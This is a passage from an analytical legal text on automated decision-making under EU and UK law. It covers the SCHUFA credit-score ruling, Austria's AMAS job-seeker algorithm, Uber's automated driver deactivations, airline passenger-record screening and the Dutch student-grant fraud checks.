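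Even a strict duty to inquire may not expose selection defects. In *Tameside*, Lord Diplock tied the duty to the question the decision-maker must answer. An investigator who stops a Universal Credit payment must answer whether the claimant's savings exceed the limit, and the bank statements settle that. Knowing that the algorithm sends her too many claims from one group would not change her answer, so the duty does not require her to ask about it. The duty would have to fall on whoever decided to use the algorithm to choose claims, a decision made before any individual case.

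## When a score counts as the decision: SCHUFA and the Austrian job-seeker algorithm

An official who decides a single case usually has no duty to ask how software selected it. Under European data protection law, however, if the software's output already counts as a decision, the person affected can challenge the software directly, and a court need not ask whether an official later corrected the fault. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit score can count as a decision. Austrian judges then had to decide whether the same reasoning covered a tool that sorted unemployed people into groups.

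### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and phrases the restriction as a right not to be subject to them. It covers decisions based on profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, reliability or performance at work. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

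The article makes exceptions where automating such a decision is necessary for a contract with the person, where EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 therefore does not apply if a human takes a meaningful part in making the decision. If a human steps in only after the affected person complains, the decision is still automated and needs one of the three exceptions. Organisations have good reason to prefer the first arrangement, because an agency that puts an official at the end of its pipeline needs no statute authorising automated decisions and avoids the extra duty to give people meaningful information about the logic involved.

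In joint guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that an organisation could not escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data. A person who routinely applies automated profiles without influencing the outcome does not count as human involvement. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022) summarise the rule as a ban on merely symbolic human intervention. The Dutch authority went a little further in draft guidance in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the draft required reviewers to have the power to overrule the software and to use that power when a case warranted it.

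This guidance concerns the quality of the last human step. It helps less when a bank's staff read every loan application carefully but nearly always follow a score another company calculated.

### A refused loan in Germany

A German consumer, whom the court papers call OQ, applied for a loan. The lender refused after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. When OQ asked about her data, the agency gave her score and outlined its method, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

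After the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, OQ appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision, given that lenders drew strongly on it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU ruled that it was.

The judges considered three conditions. The first was a "decision", which the GDPR does not define. They read the word broadly, partly because under the preamble a decision "may include a measure", and held that it could cover a calculation of someone's creditworthiness. The second, solely automated processing, was met because SCHUFA's scoring was plainly profiling. For the third, a significant effect on the person, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all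 cases" when the score was insufficient. They concluded that a score that plays a determining role in granting credit is itself a decision.

The judges asked how far the score, which SCHUFA produced without human involvement, determined what the bank did next, so they did not have to ask whether the bank employee's involvement was meaningful. The employee still decides whether to lend, but the decision that Article 22 restricts has already happened by then, and reading the file carefully cannot take the score outside the article. Commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of the factual finding about refusals. A score that lenders often ignored would presumably not have qualified.

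The Court's other argument was that there would be a gap in protection if the score were only a preparatory step and the bank's refusal were the only decision. SCHUFA would then not be making automated decisions, so the GDPR's special rule for such decisions would not require it to explain its logic to OQ. The bank might have to explain the logic if its own refusal was automated, but banks generally do not have the information. The Court thought this narrow reading would let companies circumvent Article 22.

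Once a score counts as a decision, the law prohibits it unless one of the three exceptions applies, and individuals do not have to invoke the prohibition. A national statute that authorises the scoring must contain safeguards, including appropriate statistical methods, measures to correct inaccurate data and reduce errors, the prevention of discriminatory effects, and a right to human intervention. Most of these safeguards concern the scoring itself, so an organisation with a discriminatory formula would have to change it.

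The Court of Justice left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act was a sufficient legal basis. The judges had already expressed serious doubts, because the section regulated the use of scores but not their production.

### How much reliance is enough

The Court did not specify how much reliance counts as strong. Its phrase "in almost all cases" describes the facts in Wiesbaden and was not meant as a minimum. In the English version of the judgment, the third party "draws strongly" on the score, while in the German version the contract must depend on it *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively". A bank that also checks income and existing debts might draw strongly on a score without treating it as decisive.

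Lower courts in Germany disagree about what a claimant has to prove. On one view, it is enough that lenders usually reject people with poor scores, which makes calculating the score a decision. The regional court in Bamberg awarded damages against SCHUFA in March 2025 because it considered the scoring a breach of Article 22. Other courts have dismissed such claims where the claimant could not show that a particular contract had failed because of the score. A case list from BayLfD (2025), Bavaria's data protection commissioner, includes a July 2025 order from an appeal court, the Munich Higher Regional Court, on when producing a score is an automated decision.

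The stricter view requires evidence that claimants rarely have, because they do not see the lender's file. It also fits poorly with the SCHUFA judgment, which relied on a finding about how banks generally behave. Under the broader view, a score could count as a decision about someone whom no lender ever refused. One compromise would be to accept evidence of general practice as a starting point and let the agency rebut it. An agency can ask its clients how they use its scores, which an applicant cannot realistically do.

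In February 2025, the Court of Justice clarified in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* what people can demand once a score counts as a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the agency claims trade secrecy, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. This makes the answer SCHUFA gave OQ much harder to defend.

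Regulators became more active in the same year. The privacy organisation noyb represented an Austrian who complained to the country's data protection authority about both a credit agency, KSV1870, and an energy supplier (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). Naming both companies was sensible because it made it harder for each to blame the other. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 the Austrian authority ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22. That month, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000. The company had automatically rejected credit card applications from people with good credit ratings, then failed to explain the refusals properly when the applicants asked. The Hamburg case was legally simpler because the same company ran the software and issued the refusals.

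Courts have continued to apply this reasoning. In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held in Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) that an automated result can have the necessary effect if it plays a decisive role in someone else's decision, such as a decision by a company that receives a credit report. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

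The solar company's software worked as a selection filter because it affected who got a visit. A claimant could try the same argument against a public agency. If a fraud flag leads to an investigation in almost all cases, and the investigation itself significantly affects people, the flag may be a decision even though an official later decides whether to impose a sanction. The 4,900 honest members of Group A in the earlier example would then have a decision to challenge.

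Such a claim would face two obstacles. A court would have to find the investigation serious enough, which seems likely if the agency suspends payments or visits people's homes but doubtful if it only asks for a bank statement. The agency could also look for a statute that authorises the filter, and the GDPR's preamble specifically says that national law may authorise monitoring for fraud and tax evasion. The statute would still have to include safeguards against discriminatory effects, so the agency would have to examine how its filter selects people.

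### AMAS, a tool for sorting job seekers

The AMS, Austria's public employment service, began developing AMAS (*Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem*, or labour market opportunities assistance system) in 2016 to help its advisers estimate people's chances of finding work. The AMS planned to make the tool compulsory for advisers from January 2021.

AMAS calculated the probability that a job seeker would be employed for a certain number of days within a certain period. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) lists the model's ten inputs: age group, sex, country group, education, health impairments, caring duties, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market, and how long the person had been registered with the service. The model left out factors such as motivation, addiction, debt and housing problems, which an adviser might learn about in an interview.

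The result placed each person in a group with high, medium or low prospects. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the service concentrated on finding work quickly for people with high prospects. People with medium prospects received intensive support and could use all the support measures. People with low prospects could use 90% to 95% of the measures but not the expensive specialised training.

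The idea was presumably to spend the most money where it would make the most difference. But someone the model wrongly placed in the low group could lose the course that would have led to a job. If that person stayed unemployed, the outcome would seem to confirm the prediction. The use of sex as an input was also controversial. In documentation published in 2018, Synthesis Forschung, the firm that built the model, gave an example formula that lowered the score for women, and further for those with caring duties. An accurate forecast may well have to reflect the disadvantages women face in the labour market, but using it to ration training could add to them.

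### Four rulings on one tool

The Austrian data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020. The ban would take effect the following January unless the service found a suitable legal basis by then. The authority argued that profiling produced new information about people, an "informational added value", which a statute had to mention expressly. It also considered the tool an automated decision under Article 22. Internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but the authority said that these did not bind the service and that nobody outside could check whether staff followed them. Some advisers might adopt the score without questioning it, especially as the service was shortening its consultations.

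The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It held that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention, and that the guidelines clearly left the decision to advisers. The court treated whether staff would actually follow the guidelines as a separate question that did not affect the tool's legality. The employment service therefore needed only a written instruction to keep the tool outside Article 22, whatever advisers did in practice.

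The regulator appealed, and the Supreme Administrative Court waited for the SCHUFA judgment before deciding. On 21 December 2023, two weeks after that judgment, it overturned the lower court's ruling. The court reasoned that the advisers' final say did not settle whether the score counted as the decision, because the bank in SCHUFA had also had the final say. Training and instructions might show that advisers did not rely *exclusively* on AMAS, but the score could still be *decisive* for the group in which a person ended up. On this point, the lower court had not properly established what other factors advisers considered, how much these counted, or exactly how advisers were supposed to use the result.

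The Verwaltungsgerichtshof rejected some of the regulator's arguments. It found that existing employment law was an adequate basis for the ordinary processing of job seekers' data, including relevant health data, and that profiling needed no stricter basis under those general rules. If AMAS was an automated decision, however, it needed a legal basis that met Article 22's requirements, and the statute governing the employment service contained none. The court left open whether one existed elsewhere. Much of the remaining dispute therefore depended on how much the score influenced the advisers.

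On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the employment service a second time. It accepted the SCHUFA test but distinguished the facts, finding that the advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". Advisers were allowed, and in some cases required, to depart from the score. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court did not permit an ordinary appeal, though the regulator could still try an extraordinary one.

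### The safeguards that persuaded the court

PPC Land describes the safeguards the court relied on. NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a German presentation on AI in public administration, lists several of them and adds that advisers were to treat the score as a second opinion and take clients' worries seriously. The table's right-hand column suggests evidence that would show that each safeguard worked in practice.

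| Safeguard | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|
| An adviser interviewed each person before assessing their prospects | Interviews long enough to bring out facts missing from the model |
| Training taught advisers to look for factors the model ignored, such as debt and housing | Corrections that mention those factors |
| Advisers could see a detailed explanation of each classification | Advisers using it to spot wrong or outdated data |
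| A specialist in each regional office checked scores that advisers doubted | Number of checks requested and results changed |
| The software could not overwrite an adviser's correction | A technical test |
| The service monitored corrections and could intervene if advisers routinely accepted scores | Records of interventions and what changed afterwards |
| Advisers had to discuss the assessment with clients and record disagreements, and an ombudsman took complaints | Complaints that led to a different group |

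This is a substantial list, and few of the systems described so far have anything like it. Several items also affect whether a later decision can repair an earlier fault: the adviser met the person, had information the model lacked, and could change the result. A bank employee who receives a credit score may have none of these advantages. The court therefore had good reason to treat AMAS's design differently from SCHUFA's scoring.

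The evidence about practice was weaker. Only the rule against overwriting corrections can be verified from the software alone, since the others depend on what busy advisers do. The regulator had cited expert reports on automation bias, which experiments on reviewers have since examined in more detail. The court replied that there were "no indications" that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. But this is less reassuring because AMAS never ran under the conditions that worried the regulator. The service only tried it in a voluntary pilot, which began at the end of 2018, and never introduced it as a compulsory national system.

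A high rate of agreement between advisers and the model would not settle whether the score was decisive, either. Suppose that AMAS puts 1,000 people in the low group and advisers leave 950 of them there. That is 95% agreement, which sounds like SCHUFA's "almost all". Now suppose the advisers had recorded their own assessments before seeing the score. If they would have put 930 of the same people in the low group anyway, the score changed the result for only a few. If they would have put only 600 there, the score probably changed about 350 results, and it would be hard to deny that it was decisive for those people. These figures are invented, but the employment service could have run such a comparison during the pilot. It would have directly addressed the question that the Supreme Administrative Court had sent back.

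In the court's defence, the regulator had stopped the project before its national launch, so the judges could not expect years of data from routine use. If courts never accepted a good design as evidence, no agency could introduce such a tool. It might be fairer to allow a limited launch on condition that the agency measures how much the score changes advisers' decisions and stops using it if the effect is too large.

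If the court had found that AMAS took automated decisions, Article 22 would have required the employment service to have a legal basis with safeguards against errors and discriminatory effects. Because the court found that advisers took the decisions, this requirement did not apply, even though the advisers could not change how the formula weighted its inputs. A job seeker could still have challenged the use of sex as an input under equality law or the general data protection rules.

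The employment service gained little from its victory. It had already had to delete all the data connected with AMAS, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* calls the project "definitively dead". The tool was no longer available by the time of the decision, although Eurofound describes the decision as supporting its continued use.

### Uber's drivers and the missing human

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over a more straightforward kind of automation. According to the authority, between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while they were locked out. The case began when a human rights organisation took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator.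 The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

The French regulator, the CNIL, worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the deactivations counted as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority did not have to decide how strongly a reviewer had relied on a score, because it found there was no reviewer. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and that no court has yet given a final ruling.

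Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company said that the regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that its safeguards include human reviews and a chance to appeal. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

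If Uber is right about the permanent deactivations, part of the regulator's case may fail. Uber's answer on temporary suspensions is weaker. A driver loses income during even a short suspension, and a human who reviews the account afterwards took no part in the decision to suspend. Such review is a safeguard for an automated decision, so Uber would still need one of the three exceptions to justify the suspension.

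An earlier dispute over Uber suggests that an employer must do more than put somebody in front of the screen. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered claims by drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that for several drivers the review was little more than a symbolic act. The two Uber cases and AMAS cover most of the range of human involvement. A pipeline with no human reviewer fails, as does one whose reviewer adds almost nothing, but an adviser who interviews the person and can correct the result may be enough. Many pipelines fall between the last two, with officials who sometimes disagree with the software but seldom have time to check whether it is wrong.

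### The new British rule and the EU's proposed one

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. The old article restricted all solely automated decisions with significant effects. The new ones keep a strict rule only for decisions based wholly or partly on especially sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion. An organisation may automate these only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

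For other personal data, organisations may automate significant decisions if they have an ordinary legal basis for processing the data and provide the safeguards in Article 22C. These require them to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Organisations cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis created by the same Act. For most data, British law therefore now provides for human involvement after the decision instead of before it.

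Unlike the EU's version, Article 22A also defines a solely automated decision, as one with "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Article 22D lets the government declare by regulation that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to declare that token reviews don't count, but also to approve an arrangement that a court might have doubted.

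British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it. Under the British definition, a court would more naturally ask whether the lender's staff contributed anything meaningful, given how much the refusal depended on a profile. It could still hold the refusal to be solely automated if staff nearly always followed the score. But the duties would then probably fall on the lender rather than on the agency that knows the formula, which would bring back part of the gap that worried the judges in Luxembourg.

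The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. It would also let a company rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have taken the decision instead. At present, a company may struggle to argue that automation is "necessary" when its staff could do the same job. PPC Land, which still described the text as a proposal in August 2026, suggests that Uber's conduct would have been analysed differently under the new rules. That is plausible for the contract exception, although Uber would still have had to show that suspending drivers in this way was necessary for its contracts with them. The proposal would not directly change the holding in SCHUFA, because it does not redefine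 when a score counts as a decision.

### When the AI Act treats a tool as preparatory

The EU's AI Act, which covers some of the same systems, treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including checking eligibility for essential public benefits, assessing creditworthiness and recruiting staff. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, among others. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on the output of most of these systems can also ask for an explanation of the system's role. Unlike the protection in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if the decision was not *solely* automated.

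Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or performs a task that only prepares for an assessment. Examples of preparatory tasks in the Act's preamble include indexing and searching files and translating documents. Providers judge for themselves whether the exemption applies, but must document their reasoning before putting the system on the market.

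The Act largely prevents its exemption for "preparatory" tasks from reviving the argument that SCHUFA lost, because a listed system that profiles people, as the GDPR defines profiling, is always high-risk. A credit score therefore cannot qualify for the exemption. Neither could a tool like AMAS if its use were listed, even with its output described as a second opinion.

Some influential filters could still qualify. Software that sorts benefit applications by language or by missing documents does not necessarily evaluate the applicant. But if the agency handles one pile in a week and the other in three months, the sorting may matter a great deal to someone waiting for money. The provider would have to explain why the tool does not materially influence the outcome, and replying that every applicant eventually gets the same decision would ignore the effect of the delay.

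## Human checks on automated matches: airline passenger records in the EU

The CJEU treated SCHUFA's scores as decisions because lenders nearly always followed them. By contrast, officials who screen airline passengers reject a large share of the matches their software produces. The CJEU has held that the screening system depends on this human check, but that the software must itself meet legal conditions.

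### From a booking to a police check

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR). The EU's PNR Directive, adopted in April 2016, requires airlines to send these records to the authorities for flights between the EU and the rest of the world, and lets each member state add flights within the EU. The authorities may use the records only against terrorism and serious crime. The records cover up to 19 headings, including the passenger's name, itinerary, payment details, baggage and travel agent. Much of this information comes from the passengers themselves and has not been verified.

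The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which reviewed the Directive's first two years, describes how each country's Passenger Information Unit screens the records, which it receives 24 to 48 hours before departure. The unit's software compares them with databases of wanted people and objects, such as the Schengen Information System, which European police and border forces share. The software can also apply preset criteria that describe suspicious journeys rather than known suspects. Examples include paying cash at the last minute, choosing a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would, and packing luggage that does not fit the length of the stay. After catching smugglers, staff in one country wrote criteria that later matched the booking of a passenger arrested with 4 kg of heroin.

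If the software finds a match, an official in the unit must examine it before sending it to the police, customs or another authority. That authority may not base a decision that significantly affects the passenger solely on the automated result.

The official's task depends on the kind of match. With a database match, the official often has to establish whether the passenger is the wanted person or someone with the same name, and a date of birth may settle it. With a criteria match, the passenger did fit the criteria, for example by paying cash and taking an unusual route. The official must judge whether that is suspicious enough, and may have little evidence beyond the booking that triggered the match.

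### Why the Court insisted on human review

In July 2017, the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the national law implementing the Directive. The Belgian court referred the case to the CJEU, which ruled on it in June 2022 in *Ligue des droits humains*. The CJEU found that the Directive had created "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance, but upheld the Directive on condition that governments apply it narrowly.

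Under EU law, a measure that interferes with privacy must be suitable for achieving its aim and go no further than strictly necessary. Suitability was in doubt because reviewers found in 2018 and 2019 that the software was wrong about at least five of every six people it identified. The judges replied that the system had still found some dangerous passengers, and that its suitability "essentially depends" on officials checking the matches properly. On this reasoning, a country that let the checks become a formality would weaken the legal case for screening passengers at all.

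The Court had already objected to officials acting on a database entry without checking the reasons for it. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, a 2024 speech by Judge Biltgen, who sat in the passenger records case, cites the Court's 2006 ruling against Spain. Spanish officials had turned away two Algerians, both married to Spaniards, solely because Germany had entered alerts about them without giving reasons. Advocate General Kokott, who advised the Court in that case, warned that if an alert was illegal, relying on it would continue the original breach and cause new ones.

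### The conditions on the filter

Even though people review the matches, the judges set conditions for each part of the software, starting with the databases. Units may check passengers only against databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have placed under alert, and may not search intelligence files in general. The authorities must also have objective and non-discriminatory reasons for entering someone in those databases.

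The Directive forbids preset criteria based on a passenger's race or ethnicity, religious, philosophical or political views, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation. The CJEU held that this also forbids indirect discrimination, so a neutrally worded criterion is unlawful if it puts people with one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage. The criteria must single out people whom officials might reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime, for example because of how they prepared their journey. They must take account of circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt, and staff must review them regularly and use what they learn to reduce false alarms.

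The Directive's list omits nationality, sex and age, although the records may contain all three. Someone challenging a rule based on nationality would probably have to show that it disadvantaged people of a particular ethnic origin.

The Court also held that, because the Directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, a unit may not use a self-learning system that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The Court also reasoned that if nobody can work out why a program flagged a passenger, the official cannot properly check the match and the passenger cannot effectively challenge it.

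A Verfassungsblog post from May 2023 describes this as a restriction on systems that can modify their own assessment process. The ruling is less clear about a model that learns from old bookings and then stays fixed until staff approve a new version. The wording seems to allow such a model, since a human reviews every change. But the argument about opacity would count against it if the staff could not explain the model they had approved.

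### Rules for reviewers and rights for travellers

Governments must give reviewing officials clear rules and objective criteria, so that officials in the same unit treat similar matches alike. They must also provide enough staff and equipment, and the unit must document its reviews. An official may pass on a match only if it raises a reasonable suspicion, and must withhold it if there is reason to believe the processing led to a discriminatory result. If the reviewer's conclusion differs from the software's result, the police should prefer the reviewer's conclusion where applicable.

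Asking reviewers to check the filter as well as the case is unusual. They may notice an obviously improper rule, but they can hardly tell from one booking that a rule selects too many people of one ethnic origin. The Court therefore also relied on the unit's data protection officer, who must have access to the criteria and databases, and on the national regulator, which may investigate them.

Even they would find indirect discrimination hard to measure, because units must immediately delete any booking data that reveal ethnic origin or religion. National authorities told the European Commission that they could not design criteria based on these characteristics without such data. Deleting the data may prevent a rule that mentions religion, but a rule could still use a route or travel agency closely associated with one community.

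The authorities must also ensure that a traveller can understand enough about how the criteria, the program and the reviewers' rules work to decide whether to go to court. They need not reveal the criteria at this stage, presumably because smugglers could then plan their bookings to avoid matching them. If the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them. The traveller must be able to do the same, except where state security is under threat.

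Few travellers are likely to get that far. A passenger stopped by customs officers at the airport may think the search was random, and one cleared by an official before landing will probably never hear about the match.

### How many matches survive

The European Commission has published the percentage of passengers whom software flagged and the percentage whom officials then passed on. The German government (Bundesregierung) has published more detail in two replies to opposition members of parliament, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). The last column below is calculated from these figures.

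| | Flagged by software | Passed on after review | Share that survived review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 0.25% of passengers | 0.04% of passengers | about 16% |
| EU, 2019 | 0.59% of passengers | 0.11% of passengers | about 19% |
| Germany, 2024 | 214,240 cases | 89,982 cases | 42% |
| Germany, 2025 | 247,042 cases | 100,406 cases | 41% |

Based on the rounded EU percentages for 2019, reviewers rejected about 81% of matches, slightly less than the five in six that the Court mentioned. Out of every million passengers that year, the software flagged about 5,900 and officials cleared about 4,800. The higher German shares do not show that the technology has improved, because Germany counts cases instead of passengers and its mix of databases may differ from those of other countries.

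German reviewers rejected 59% of cases in 2025, so they were not approving everything. The unit had about a hundred staff in June 2026. If all of them only reviewed matches, each would handle roughly eleven per working day, which leaves enough time to compare identities. However, some of the staff must have other work, including answering thousands of requests from investigators for past records.

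An official may reject a match that identified the right person because the offence seems too minor for the Directive, so a rejected match is not always a false alarm. Passing review also does not show that a match was useful. In 2025, German border police and customs found the wanted person and acted on the alert 12,819 times, including 1,556 arrests. Another 76,204 transmissions concerned searches for objects, and the government has not evaluated their results. Passenger Information Units in some other countries also complained to the Commission that the police rarely told them what happened to the matches they sent.

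The German totals are almost useless for judging the preset criteria. Only 4,615 of the 247,042 cases in 2025 came from criteria, and the government did not report separately how many of those cases reviewers accepted. The acceptance rate for database cases would be about 41.4% if reviewers had rejected every criteria case and about 39.5% if they had accepted every one, so the overall rate is compatible with criteria that are always wrong or always right.

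### The travellers nobody checked

The German figures for 2025 cover nearly 177 million passengers, with frequent flyers counted more than once, and the software flagged about one in 700. Human review upheld 41% of these matches. Because that rate covers only flagged passengers, it would be the same whether the software missed a hundred dangerous travellers or ten thousand. The CJEU acknowledged that the software could miss people, but had figures only for false alarms.

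Investigators discover some misses later, when they arrest someone for smuggling and look up that person's past flights. A unit could use such cases to estimate how often its software had failed to flag offenders, but the estimate would cover only offenders the police eventually caught. The unit would also have to work quickly, because the Court ruled that governments may not keep the records of all passengers for longer than six months. Germany deleted more than 585 million records in 2025 for this reason.

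An agency can check its filter for benefit claims by opening a random sample of the files the filter did not select. The same check is harder to justify for airline passengers, because it would intrude on the privacy of people whom nobody suspects. Officials would have to read their travel records and, to test the criteria for drug smuggling properly, search their luggage as well. A small sample might still be defensible if it exposed a rule that was wrongly flagging thousands of innocent travellers.

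### A required check that does not excuse the filter

Under the ruling, human review is necessary but not sufficient. This seems right, because reviewers and rules for the filter address different faults. A reviewer can protect a passenger who shares a name with a fugitive, but even perfect reviewers could not have corrected the uneven selection of Groups A and B. A rule against indirect discrimination applies to the selection itself.

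Earlier practice shows why both the human check and the ban on discriminatory criteria are needed. By 2020, every country the European Commission had assessed had written the human check into its law, but four had not correctly adopted the ban. A government that assumed human review would correct for discriminatory criteria could have regarded that failure as harmless.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, takes the same approach further. Its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) says that the facts behind a decision to target certain travellers must already be capable of supporting a reasonable suspicion before the software runs, and that the later human check is an additional safeguard. Taken literally, this standard is hard for a rule about cash payments and unusual routes to meet, since most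 people who fit the rule may be innocent. The Court did not say how many false alarms would be too many, and it upheld a system in which most matches were wrong.

### Objections and compliance

Governments objected most strongly to the limits on screening flights within the EU. Unless a country faces a genuine terrorist threat, it may screen only those routes, airports or travel patterns for which it has specific indications. Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights, Member States seek a response* reports that the Czech government, then chairing meetings of EU ministers, saw "strong operational reasons" to continue screening these flights. Several countries said that screening only some of them had significant disadvantages. One likely disadvantage is that criminals could switch to other routes, a risk the Court had accepted as a reason to screen all flights into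 and out of the EU.

The six-month limit also conflicts with what security agencies wanted. Before the ruling, they had told the European Commission that they wanted five years of records because investigations are slow. The Commission added that staff need records of ordinary travel over a long period to write accurate criteria, especially for rare or seasonal threats. This argument has some merit, since better criteria would mean fewer false alarms, but the evidence for it is mostly successful cases, which cannot show how much accuracy the extra years would add. The Court does allow longer storage when objective evidence connects a passenger with terrorism or serious crime.

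Privacy groups thought the judges had conceded too much. EDRi regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022) that the Directive had survived at all. Better reviewers cannot answer an objection to screening everybody, because the screening happens before there is any match to review. The Commission argues in its defence that the comparison produces no match for the vast majority of passengers, so nobody looks at their data any further. This offers some reassurance to passengers worried about officials reading their travel histories, but they must still undergo a police check every time they fly.

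Compliance has been slow. At a meeting in November 2022, members of the European Parliament accused governments of trying to get around the ruling, according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*. In March 2025, the EDPB said that some countries had begun to adapt but that there was still a "substantial lack of implementation efforts".

Germany has changed its practice on storage, but its screening of flights within the EU has grown. It processed about 540,000 such flights in 2024 and 632,000 in 2025, and by the end of 2025 it covered every incoming route from the rest of the EU. The government says it selects routes by assessing risk. The EDPB considers that even complete coverage can be lawful if the authorities have assessed each flight individually and keep the need under review, so the legality of the German practice depends on the quality of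 those assessments.

The requirement to review criteria regularly is just as hard to check from outside. Germany had 83 sets of criteria in use in October 2025, according to its government. Seventeen had been running for more than a year, and the oldest dated from December 2021, six months before the ruling. Staff may have reviewed the oldest set repeatedly and found that it still worked, but the government published only its start date and running time, not how many travellers it had flagged or how many of them human reviewers had cleared.

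## Discriminatory selection before a human check: Dutch student grants

German officials who screen airline passengers reject more than half of the software's matches, so their review limits the harm a bad match can do. Officials at DUO (Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs), the Dutch student finance agency, also worked from a list drawn up by software, but they made the selection more uneven. In 2024, a Dutch court refused to consider what inspectors had found on a home visit because of how the agency had chosen whom to visit.

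DUO pays students a larger grant if they live away from their parents. Some students register at another address to get the extra money while still living at home. After press reports and parliamentary questions about this in 2009, the education ministry and DUO developed a system of checks. They piloted it and used it from 2012 to June 2023.

### From a risk score to a home visit

The first step was a simple formula with fixed weights and no machine learning, according to *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study that DUO commissioned from the non-profit organisation Algorithm Audit. The formula gave every recipient points for type of education, age, and the distance between the student's registered address and the parents' address. Vocational students scored higher than university students, younger students higher than older ones, and students close to their parents higher than those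 far away. The total ran from 0 to 180. The formula put each student in one of six categories, including one for students whose risk it could not calculate because DUO had no address for their parents.

A DUO employee then went down the list for a region, starting with the highest scores, and chose whom to check. Work instructions told staff to leave out some groups, such as students in shared student houses or care institutions. Reasons to check a student included too many residents for the size of the home, registration with relatives and, once again, a short distance to the parents' home.

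Next, an outside firm visited the address or questioned the neighbours, then wrote a report. DUO staff read it and decided whether the student was entitled to the larger grant. If not, DUO reclaimed the extra money and could add a fine.

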